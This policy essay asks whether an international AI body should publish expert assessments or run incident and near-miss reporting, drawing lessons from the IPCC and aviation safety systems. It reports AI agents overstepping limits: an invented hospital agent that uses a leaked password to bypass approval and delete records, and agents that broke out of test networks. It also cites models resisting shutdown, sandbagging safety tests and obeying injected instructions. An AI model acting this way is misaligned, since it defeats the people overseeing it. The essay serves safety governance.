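# Should an International AI Body Track Incidents and Near Misses or Publish Assessments?

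## Assessments, incidents and near misses: the choice and its terms

An international body that watches for dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) can work in two ways. It can appoint a panel of experts to weigh the published evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, and publish their findings in periodic reports called assessments. Or it can run a standing incident-reporting system, which receives, checks, analyses and shares accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did. A government that wants to fund early warning has to choose the panel, the reporting system or both.

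By late 2026 an international assessment panel was operating and an incident-reporting system had been proposed. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts write regular independent reports for governments and have no regulatory role, according to UN News (2026). On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a pilot for sharing information on serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

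### From hazard to harm

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or broke a limit that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard worked. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to either of them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a sequence in which contact with the outside world turns a hazard into what they call a situation. The situation then leads to an event, which is a near miss if it could have done harm and a harm event if it did.

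In an invented example of this chain, a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to keep its appointment system running. During training, the agent picked up a habit of removing whatever stops it from finishing a task. That habit is the hazard, and it may do no damage for months. The situation arises when the hospital connects the agent to the live appointment records and lets it propose deletions, which a technician must approve. One night the disk is too full for an update, so the agent proposes deleting a large table that holds next month's bookings. The technician reads the request and refuses it, which makes this a near miss.

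A week later the disk fills up again. This time the agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to bypass the approval step and deletes the table. A backup restores the bookings before the clinics open. Nobody is harmed, but the agent has broken a limit the hospital set, so this is already an incident. Under Wei and Heim's definition, which depends only on harm, it would still be a near miss. If the backup had failed, patients would have missed treatment, which is the harm at the end of the chain.

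The refused request in the first week contained most of what the hospital needed to know: the habit, the permission and the table at risk. It did no harm, but it could easily have gone unreported, because a technician who sees only a silly request has no particular reason to tell anyone.

The hospital's agent is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as in the $25.6 million financial scam that Wei and Heim list among recent cases. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that criminals have used AI systems to assist in cyberattacks (misuse) and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down (misalignment). Fraud victims have a reason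 to complain, but a misaligned agent inside a company may leave only log entries that no one outside the company can read. A reporting system that relies on victims will therefore probably collect many reports of misuse and few of misalignment.

### Where the definitions part

Organisations that count AI incidents disagree about whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that actually harmed people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines the OECD's second term, "AI hazard", as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". OECD experts took more than 18 months to agree on this distinction between actual and potential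 harm (*Name it to tame it*). Readers comparing sources could confuse the terms, because the OECD uses "hazard" for an event, while Wei and Heim use it for the condition that precedes one.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, uses "incident" for both what the OECD calls incidents and what it calls hazards. Its definition begins with "an alleged harm or near harm event" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). If the hospital sent its two events to both organisations, the database could record two incidents and the OECD only two hazards. Legal definitions are narrower still. The European Union's AI Act requires serious harm, while California's SB 53 also covers one case without it, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

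The other disagreement is about whether events inside a laboratory count. The OECD's definition refers to the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, so something that happens in training or testing can qualify. The AI Incident Database, as Perset and colleagues describe it, indexes harms and near harms from deployment. SB 53 can cover events inside the developer's premises but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception is sensible because testers deliberately try to make models misbehave, and a register that recorded every successful attempt would fill up with test results.

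The boundary is harder to maintain when a test affects the outside world. AsiaOne noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable models, both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own, in Anthropic's case during testing. Signs of misalignment in particular often appear first in the laboratory. A definition that covers only events after public release therefore shortens the warning time, which is the time between the first usable signal of a danger and serious harm from it.

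### What early warning involves

People use "early warning" to mean noticing a new kind of failure, judging how common and serious it is, or getting someone to act. A body can do one of these well and the others badly.

Reports have an obvious advantage in detecting failures, because a single good one can be enough. Tests before release probe for failures that testers have thought of, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use brings others, through unexpected behaviour, attacks and unplanned uses. Automated monitoring does not catch every failure either. In a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Still, a panel of scientists can sometimes notice a failure before any accident. The shutdown experiments, for example, came from researchers who were looking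 for failures.

Raw reports are weakest as a basis for judgment. Ten reports of agents deleting records could come from a thousand deployments or from ten million. If the number doubles in a year, agents may have become worse or more common, or users may have become more willing to report. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread across many separate deployments. Experts writing an assessment can compare reports with experiments and usage data, and can acknowledge when the evidence is thin. On the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors, the UN panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise required, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A register of past events could hardly settle that question, and it would be unwise to wait for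 enough incidents to do so.

Neither publishing assessments nor tracking incidents is enough by itself to make anyone act. On the United Nations page that presents the panel's findings, Secretary-General António Guterres urges leaders to act on the shared evidence and warns that "the cost of waiting is rising", but leaders can ignore his appeal. The recipients of an incident report have more direct options, which Wei and Heim sort into sharing the information with others in the field, disclosing it publicly, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. But these options can conflict. A company that expects a fine will be slow to report voluntarily, and Wei and Heim found that systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies to account are rare in practice. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. An international body therefore has to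 decide early whether its reports are meant to help engineers improve safety or to help regulators enforce rules.

### Four tests

Speed, coverage, credibility and usefulness for action are the four tests on which the approaches can be compared.

Speed depends on two delays. The detection lag runs from an event to the moment its operator notices it. The disclosure lag runs from then until the operator tells an authority, the affected party or the public. A reporting rule can shorten the disclosure lag, but it does little to shorten the detection lag unless it also requires operators to monitor their systems. An assessment is subject to both delays, plus the time researchers need to study an event and experts need to weigh the studies. The United Nations panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time it exists,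 it may be too late to make them.

Coverage is the share of the relevant dangers that a method can detect. Reporting in older industries can achieve very high coverage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems, with most reports coming through one central channel and the rest through at least ten others. But a bird strike is hard to miss and has trained witnesses, whereas knowledge of an AI failure may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider, the maker of an app and its users. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, the developer may see nothing. Assessments can cover dangers that have not yet caused an event, but only as far as someone has published research or handed over data.

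Both approaches are less credible because they depend on developers. Government experts mostly receive the test results that companies choose to share, according to the UN panel, and companies largely design the tests as well. A panel can partly offset this with the standing and variety of its members. A reporting system needs a way to check what it receives, and a second source helps, which was part of Wong's case for the pilot. Wong argued that governments and businesses that use AI have serious failures and near misses of their own, and that these may not trigger any existing duty to report even though others could learn from them.

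An output is useful for action if the person who reads it knows what to change. The hospital would need to learn that a password was in a log file, and that would require records of what the agent did, what permissions it had and who had approved them. Wei and Heim observe that independent databases often lack the information needed for safety learning. An assessment serves other readers, such as a minister drafting a law or setting a budget. Even those readers get no instructions from the UN panel, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

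### What to build first

In February 2026 Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure for frontier AI to develop now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The theoretical support comes from normal accident theory, which Wei and Heim invoke. It holds that systems this complex will sooner or later have severe accidents whatever the checks beforehand, so it is sensible to learn quickly from small ones. Perset and colleagues expect that countries which build separate systems now and try to align them afterwards will pay more for a worse result. Singapore's pilot would begin with this alignment, by agreeing on categories of incident and on what information to share. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border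 AI Incident Reports* (2026), participation would be voluntary, and Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

The incidents-first view assumes that smaller events of the same kind precede disasters, which nobody has yet shown to be true for AI. If they do, a system that catches near misses provides early warning, but it can provide none if the first event of its kind is the catastrophe itself.

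At a session on 20 February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), UN panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio emphasised independent scientific assessment of capabilities and risks, while acknowledging deep uncertainty. The case for starting with assessments is strongest for governments outside the few countries that build frontier models. Most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models themselves, the UN panel writes, and the developers set their own risk thresholds without standardised outside verification. Such a government could receive a hundred incident reports and be unable to tell which mattered. The main argument against starting with assessments is the evidence dilemma, which the panel describes as serious, though not insurmountable.

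A third position is that assessments should draw on incident data, among other sources. The panel leans this way. Its members list incident reporting, along with anonymised usage patterns and outcomes reported by users, as part of the "continuous measurement" of AI systems after release, and they compare the growth of incident databases to established practice in other high-consequence industries. This division of labour seems the most reasonable, since people close to an event can notice it and people with more time and a wider view can judge it. But it depends on somebody already collecting the data. Established high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Confidentiality is also a difficulty, because a company that describes a near miss in confidence will not expect a public assessment to cite it.

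## Writing a scientific assessment: steps, content and delay

Panels that assess AI take their method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC reviews published research rather than conducting its own. Its authors judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion and explain the result to governments.

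An IPCC report starts with a mandate. Member governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists picks the authors. The authors set an evidence cut-off, a date after which they consider no new studies. They write a first draft for outside experts to review, a second for experts and governments, and then a final one. Government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and authors attend to object to any change that contradicts the science. The IPCC then releases the report. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the cut-off was 31 January and the release was 9 August, so the last stages alone took more than six months.

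A government whose delegates accepted every sentence of a summary cannot easily dispute it afterwards. But line-by-line approval gives each delegation a chance to soften what it dislikes. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Institutions that fail to balance these needs, Oweke writes, lose authority and decline.

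### Two AI panels without government approval

Both international assessments of AI leave out the last political step. Governments commissioned the older one, the International AI Safety Report, at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared the following May. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

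For the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The government nominees gave only technical feedback, so no government could delete text.

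The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel must write an annual report and may add shorter thematic briefs, but its mandate excludes military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, with no more than two from any nationality. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their term runs to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026).

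The members first met on 3 March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Their findings do not need UN approval. The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it.

Outsiders may find it hard to see how such a panel reached its wording. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) lists the panel's "structural opacity" among four complaints. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so readers can trace why a sentence changed. A new AI body could copy that practice with little effort.

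### The warnings before the summer of 2026

The two panels had warned about loss of control, deception and misuse several times before the summer of 2026. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported a broad consensus that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, and wide disagreement about the next several years. Their October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), added that new training techniques let systems work on their own for longer, which made oversight harder. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked these capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

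The UN panel was blunter in its report on 1 July, writing that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that evidence was growing that AI agents already violated instructions. It added that oversight methods did not robustly cover agents that scheme or hide their capabilities.

According to Fattahi's (2026) summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the February 2026 edition warned that models were learning to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The UN panel added that a model that recognises a test and can deceive might deliberately do badly on it, and so hide a dangerous capability. The panel cited a 2024 survey on deception and a May 2025 paper on test awareness, so governments that read its report in July 2026 were getting evidence that was one to two years old.

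The UN panel's warnings about misuse, at least for cyberattacks, were much more specific than its passage on loss of control, which includes no model, failure rate or date. The panel described an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. The panel also reported that when attackers hid instructions in documents or code that popular AI coding agents read, the agents carried out the harmful commands up to 84% of the time, a figure that companies using such agents can act on.

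While the panel was finishing its report, the danger it described in general terms was already emerging. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

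That is a fair claim, and at least the capability was foreseeable. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. But even someone who knew the three conditions could not have known that they were about to coincide in one company's test environment without access to that environment.

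The UN panel did discuss how to get information of this kind. It listed incident reporting as one possible source and noted that AI producers have no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy. It also wrote that reporting rules for agents must account for attribution (who was responsible for an agent) and operational control (who could have stopped it). Yet its seven examples of areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, which ranged from productivity to the AI supply chain, did not include how often deployed agents disobey instructions. By September the panel was more direct about the gap, finding that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

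### How late a finding arrives

The delay in an assessment can be calculated from its schedule. Suppose a panel publishes every C months and stops accepting evidence L months before each release. A finding that appears at a random time waits between zero and C months for the next cut-off, or C/2 months on average, and then another L months for the release.

average delay = C/2 + L

longest delay = C + L

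A yearly report with a three-month lag therefore has an average delay of 6 + 3 = 9 months. A finding that just misses the cut-off is published 15 months later.

| Schedule | Months between reports | Months from cut-off to release | Average delay (months) | Longest delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC physical-science reports, 2013 to 2021 | about 94 | about 6 | about 53 | about 100 |
| Yearly report | 12 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
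| Yearly report, faster release | 12 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Report or update every six months | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Update every three months, faster release | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Cutting the lag by a month shortens the average delay by a month, compared with only two weeks for the same cut to the cycle. A panel that wants to be faster should therefore look first at how long it spends on review, editing and translation. The UN panel completed these steps quickly, since its report of 1 July cites evidence from May. It must present its findings at each UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the next is on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the panel reports then with a similar lag, the average delay will be about six and a half months. A comprehensive report will probably need a longer review.

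The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 during the nine-month average delay of a yearly report, so the assessment that reaches a minister describes systems much weaker than those in use.

The International AI Safety Report began publishing interim updates because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They released the first update in October 2025. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

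The two updates cut the average wait between a finding and the next publication from six months to a little over three. The gaps between publications were about eight and a half months, six weeks and ten weeks, so a finding made at a random moment would most likely fall into the long first gap. If the panel had spaced the updates evenly, the average wait would have been about two months. These figures exclude the lag from cut-off to release. The wait was shorter only for topics the updates covered. The October update dealt with capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and oversight, so a finding about fraud, for instance, might have had to wait for the February edition.

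Thematic briefs let a panel choose when to publish. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026 and OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. If it had saved the analysis for the Dialogue in May 2027, governments would have waited more than nine months. The panel published sooner partly by releasing an "advance unedited version", which leaves more room for errors. Its next brief, listed in November in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, was on a different subject, so briefs do not provide regular monitoring of any one danger.

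### When clear evidence comes too late

The formula measures delay only from the date a finding becomes public. It leaves out the detection lag, the disclosure lag and the time researchers need to study the event. No publication schedule shortens these earlier delays, which add to the evidence dilemma. The United Nations (2026) described that dilemma as a crucial challenge for decision-makers when it announced the preliminary report.

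Suppose that a new kind of failure shows its first signs twelve months before it causes serious harm. Researchers need four months to study the signs and publish, and a yearly assessment adds nine, so governments receive the finding a month after the harm. With a brief that takes two months, they would receive it after six months and have six left to respond. But if the panel waits for a second and third study to confirm the first, most of those six months are lost.

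A panel can avoid some of this delay by reporting weak evidence early and stating how weak it is. The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for this, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The UN panel's brief gives no probability or timing for a severe loss of control. That may well be honest, since nobody has a reliable basis for a number, but ministers then have to guess how urgent the problem is. Even without a probability, it would help if the panel stated what new evidence would change its judgment.

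### What incident counts cannot supply

An assessment can show that a danger is growing before any incident occurs. The UN panel reports results on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software across 1,507 tasks. The success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. An incident register could have stayed empty over the same period.

Experts can also combine results that mean little separately. For example, one experiment shows that models recognise tests, and another shows that they deceive. Together, these results cast doubt on the safety tests that governments and companies rely on. No single incident report would contain that conclusion. Incident systems may exclude such experiments by design, as California's law excludes deception in tests meant to elicit it.

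Some harms should be assessed before they happen. According to Fattahi, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found potential for misuse in 23% of high-performing biological AI tools. A government can use that figure, which it could not get from past attacks, to decide which tools to examine more closely. The figure does not measure how many people could build a weapon with these tools.

Finally, an assessment gives governments a common account of the evidence, which is most useful to countries with few experts of their own. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The panel's report went to every government on the same morning, and António Guterres told them "We can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific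 Panel* (2026).

How far governments accept this account is less certain. Governments agree to the IPCC's summaries, whereas only the UN panel's members agree to its report. The United States voted against appointing those members, and it has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters. Its government can therefore treat the report as advice from outsiders on the systems that matter most.

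### Whether consensus weakens a warning

Many people suspect that a large panel can agree only on mild wording, and only after a long time. The IPCC's history lends this some support. In 2007 it projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out future rapid changes in ice sheet flow, because the published studies gave no agreed basis for estimating them. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but many readers probably remembered only the numbers. In 2013, with more studies available, the range was 26 to 82 centimetres.

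Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different complaint about agreed language, which is that the preliminary report's definition of AI, agreed by 40 experts, avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio sees this as an attempt at neutrality that hides who is accountable, and expects policies based on the report to have the same fault. Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that the panel's September brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem of the model. They add that liability for the company would be reason enough to act, without a contested story about catastrophe.

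These critics have a point about responsibility, but they do not show that consensus makes warnings timid. Tucker and colleagues think the panel overemphasized loss of control, and the panel's press release for the brief warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A panel can also report its members' disagreements instead of averaging their views. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and its brief records that some experts find human extinction from AI plausible while others dismiss it.

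The delay is a real drawback, although the September brief shows that 40 people can publish within two months if they accept an unedited text. The earlier warnings were probably vague mostly because data were missing. The same 40 members agreed on exact figures for cyberattacks, where companies and researchers had published results. They gave no comparable figures for loss of control, most likely because the companies that could have supplied them had not. A smaller panel, or one that voted instead of seeking consensus, would have lacked the same figures.

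## Collecting near misses: how aviation does it

Airlines hold most of the evidence about their own failures, much as AI developers do. But over eight decades, governments have built rules that bring much of this evidence to people outside the airline. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, publishes the main rules as annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 governs the investigation of accidents and the more serious near misses. Annex 19 covers safety management, including protecting what people report.

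### One close call, from the cockpit to the archive

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided near the city of Yaizu. A trainee controller meant to tell flight 958 to descend but gave the wrong flight number, so flight 907 began to descend instead. The collision-avoidance systems on board, which track nearby aircraft, told flight 907 to climb and flight 958 to descend. Flight 907's captain kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended until the crews saw each other. Flight 907 dived at the last second, and the aircraft passed less than 200 metres apart. The dive injured about 100 people on flight 907, nine of them seriously.

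The crew reported the near collision to air traffic control, and Japan's accident investigation commission took over. Annex 13 requires the country where an event happens to investigate any accident, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures someone, badly damages the aircraft or leaves it missing. The country must also investigate a "serious incident", in which an accident was highly probable, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. A near collision that forces a crew to swerve is a standard example. The injuries made the Yaizu event an accident in law, but Japan would have had to investigate it even if nobody had been hurt.

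*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), published by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, describes the current procedure. The investigating country notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the operator's home country, and in most cases ICAO. Each of those countries may send a representative with advisers, so American investigators can take part wherever an American-built jet crashes. A preliminary report with the established facts is due within 30 days, although the investigating country may keep it confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The participating countries then get 30 days to comment on a draft of the final report, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators append any comments they reject to the final report.

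The final report sets out facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The country should publish it within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the event. It also sends ICAO a coded record for the Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP) database. The record gives the class of event, date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight and type of occurrence, so an analyst in another country can find similar events without already knowing about them.

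The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Courts still can. Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor over the Yaizu event, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2010. A controller who knows of that case has reason to be careful about what to tell an investigator.

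The Japanese commission published its final report on 12 July 2002, more than 17 months after the near miss. It recommended that ICAO make clear that pilots should obey the collision-avoidance system even when a controller tells them otherwise. Eleven days earlier, a passenger jet and a cargo jet had collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed the controller and the other had followed the system. ICAO tightened its rules in November 2003. The Überlingen crews needed the lesson from the near miss, but the investigation finished too late. Even an earlier recommendation would not have been binding. A country that receives one must reply within 90 days but may decline to act.

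### What ICAO leaves to others

ICAO writes the standards, keeps the ADREP database and audits national authorities. It does not investigate crashes, and its officials join an investigation only when the investigating country asks them to, according to an ICAO fact sheet. It cannot fine a government that ignores the rules, and a government that does not want to follow a standard can notify ICAO that its practice differs. Its audits do reveal weaknesses, however. In 2025 the average score for national safety oversight was 69%, and the weakest areas included fixing known problems and keeping enough qualified staff, according to results ICAO published in July 2026.

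National authorities investigate, license and punish. Airlines run their own safety departments, which receive most reports first and can often act on them without waiting for anyone else.

Aviation has no worldwide pool of near misses. ADREP holds coded records of events that countries have investigated, but the much larger collections of reports and flight data are regional or national. In ICAO's *Need for a Global Framework for Aviation Safety Data and Intelligence Management* (2024), European countries, Singapore and the United States listed separate programmes in Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region and asked ICAO to help connect them. The United States and Australia wrote in ICAO's *Facilitating Safety Intelligence Through Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024) that authorities lacked a structured way to exchange such data. A single international database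 of AI near misses would therefore be something that aviation has not built, even with a treaty and 80 years of practice.

### Mandatory reports, voluntary reports and flight data

Aviation law lists events that crews, controllers and mechanics must report, and Annex 13 requires every country to run a system for receiving these mandatory reports. The reports are a good way to learn that a listed event has happened, but they are less useful for explaining it. ICAO warns in its guidance on safety data that mandatory reports may contain the bare minimum, and that people who expect bad consequences work hard to avoid having to report.

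Annex 19 therefore also requires a voluntary reporting system to capture what the mandatory one does not. A pilot who misheard an instruction but noticed in time may have no legal duty to report it, yet can explain why it was easy to mishear. ICAO distinguishes confidential reports, where a designated custodian knows the reporter's identity, from anonymous ones, where nobody does. Anonymity is safer for reporters, but analysts cannot ask them follow-up questions. ICAO regards a shift from anonymous to confidential reports as a sign that people trust the system more.

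Flight data can reveal problems without anyone reporting them. Recorders store measurements throughout each flight, and software searches them for events such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. ICAO requires airlines to run such a programme for aircraft over 27 tonnes. Analysing flight data shortens the detection lag because the crew does not have to notice a problem or admit to it, but the data show only what the aircraft did, not why. If an airline finds that its crews arrive too high at one airport on one flight in ten, it may take a pilot's report to explain that controllers there keep aircraft high until the last minute.

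Pooling these sources can reveal a new danger before it causes a crash. In the incident reports that airlines share through an IATA exchange, reported jamming of satellite navigation rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing, in which a false signal misleads the aircraft about its position, rose by 193% (IATA (2026)). Some of the increase may come from crews learning to recognise the problem, but a regulator could start working on it without knowing the exact rate.

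All of this depends on what else a government may do with the information. Annex 19 requires countries to protect safety data and the people who supply them from uses other than safety, such as disciplinary action. Exceptions include gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime, and cases where a competent authority decides that justice requires disclosure. The United States has gone further than many countries by writing limits on the disclosure of voluntary reports into statute. Protection can also make the data less useful. According to the American and Australian paper, data with the identities left in are the richest to analyse, so removing details to reassure reporters may remove information that somebody needed.

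### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details to pilots elsewhere, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

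The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such accounts, but it also suspends pilots' licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked the space agency NASA to run it. NASA had experts in human error and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and offers the incentive to use it.

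A reporter fills in a form that includes a strip with their name and contact details. A safety analyst reads the report and may call the reporter to clarify something. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the reporter while keeping the details that matter for safety. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who holds the only proof of having filed. The cleaned report can go into a searchable public database.

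That proof is valuable because the FAA offers limited immunity to pilots who report to NASA. Its rules bar it from using the report as evidence in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still record it, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who filed within ten days, committed the violation inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. Immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

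ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. When a report suggests a hazard that needs correcting, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. It issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. An organisation that wants large numbers of candid reports must therefore pay experts to read many that don't lead to an alert.

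The reports revealed early on that distraction was a hazard. A 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, had already drawn attention to crews who chatted during an approach. In the first years of ASRS, crews who had landed safely described missing an altitude or an instruction while they did paperwork or dealt with the cabin, which suggested that the problem was common. In 1981 the FAA introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA writes that ASRS had considerable input into the rule.

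The reports cannot measure how common a hazard is. NASA states on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it does not verify or validate them, and it warns users that they are not a statistical sample. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears losing a licence is more likely to file than one who does not. When reports to a smaller programme for business aviation fell in 2025, its operator, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), could not tell whether flying had become safer or fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025) judged the second explanation more likely, since reports to ASRS had stayed high. ACSF (2026) concludes that its data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot show how much the risk has changed. That may be enough for early warning, but it would not tell a minister whether a policy had worked.

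### Reports that never appear

Even for accidents, where the duty to investigate is strictest, many investigations never produce a final report. Countries completed only 63% of the investigations into 203 accidents in IATA's records between 2019 and 2023. An earlier IATA count, which covered accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023, found public final reports for 57%, according to FlightGlobal. In November 2026, IATA's director of safety, Mark Searle, said about half of accidents had a published report and saw no real progress, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The figures differ because they cover different events and years, and because some completed reports are not public.

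The regional differences in IATA's figures are large.

| Region | Investigations of 2019–2023 accidents completed | Accidents per million flights, average 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
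| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

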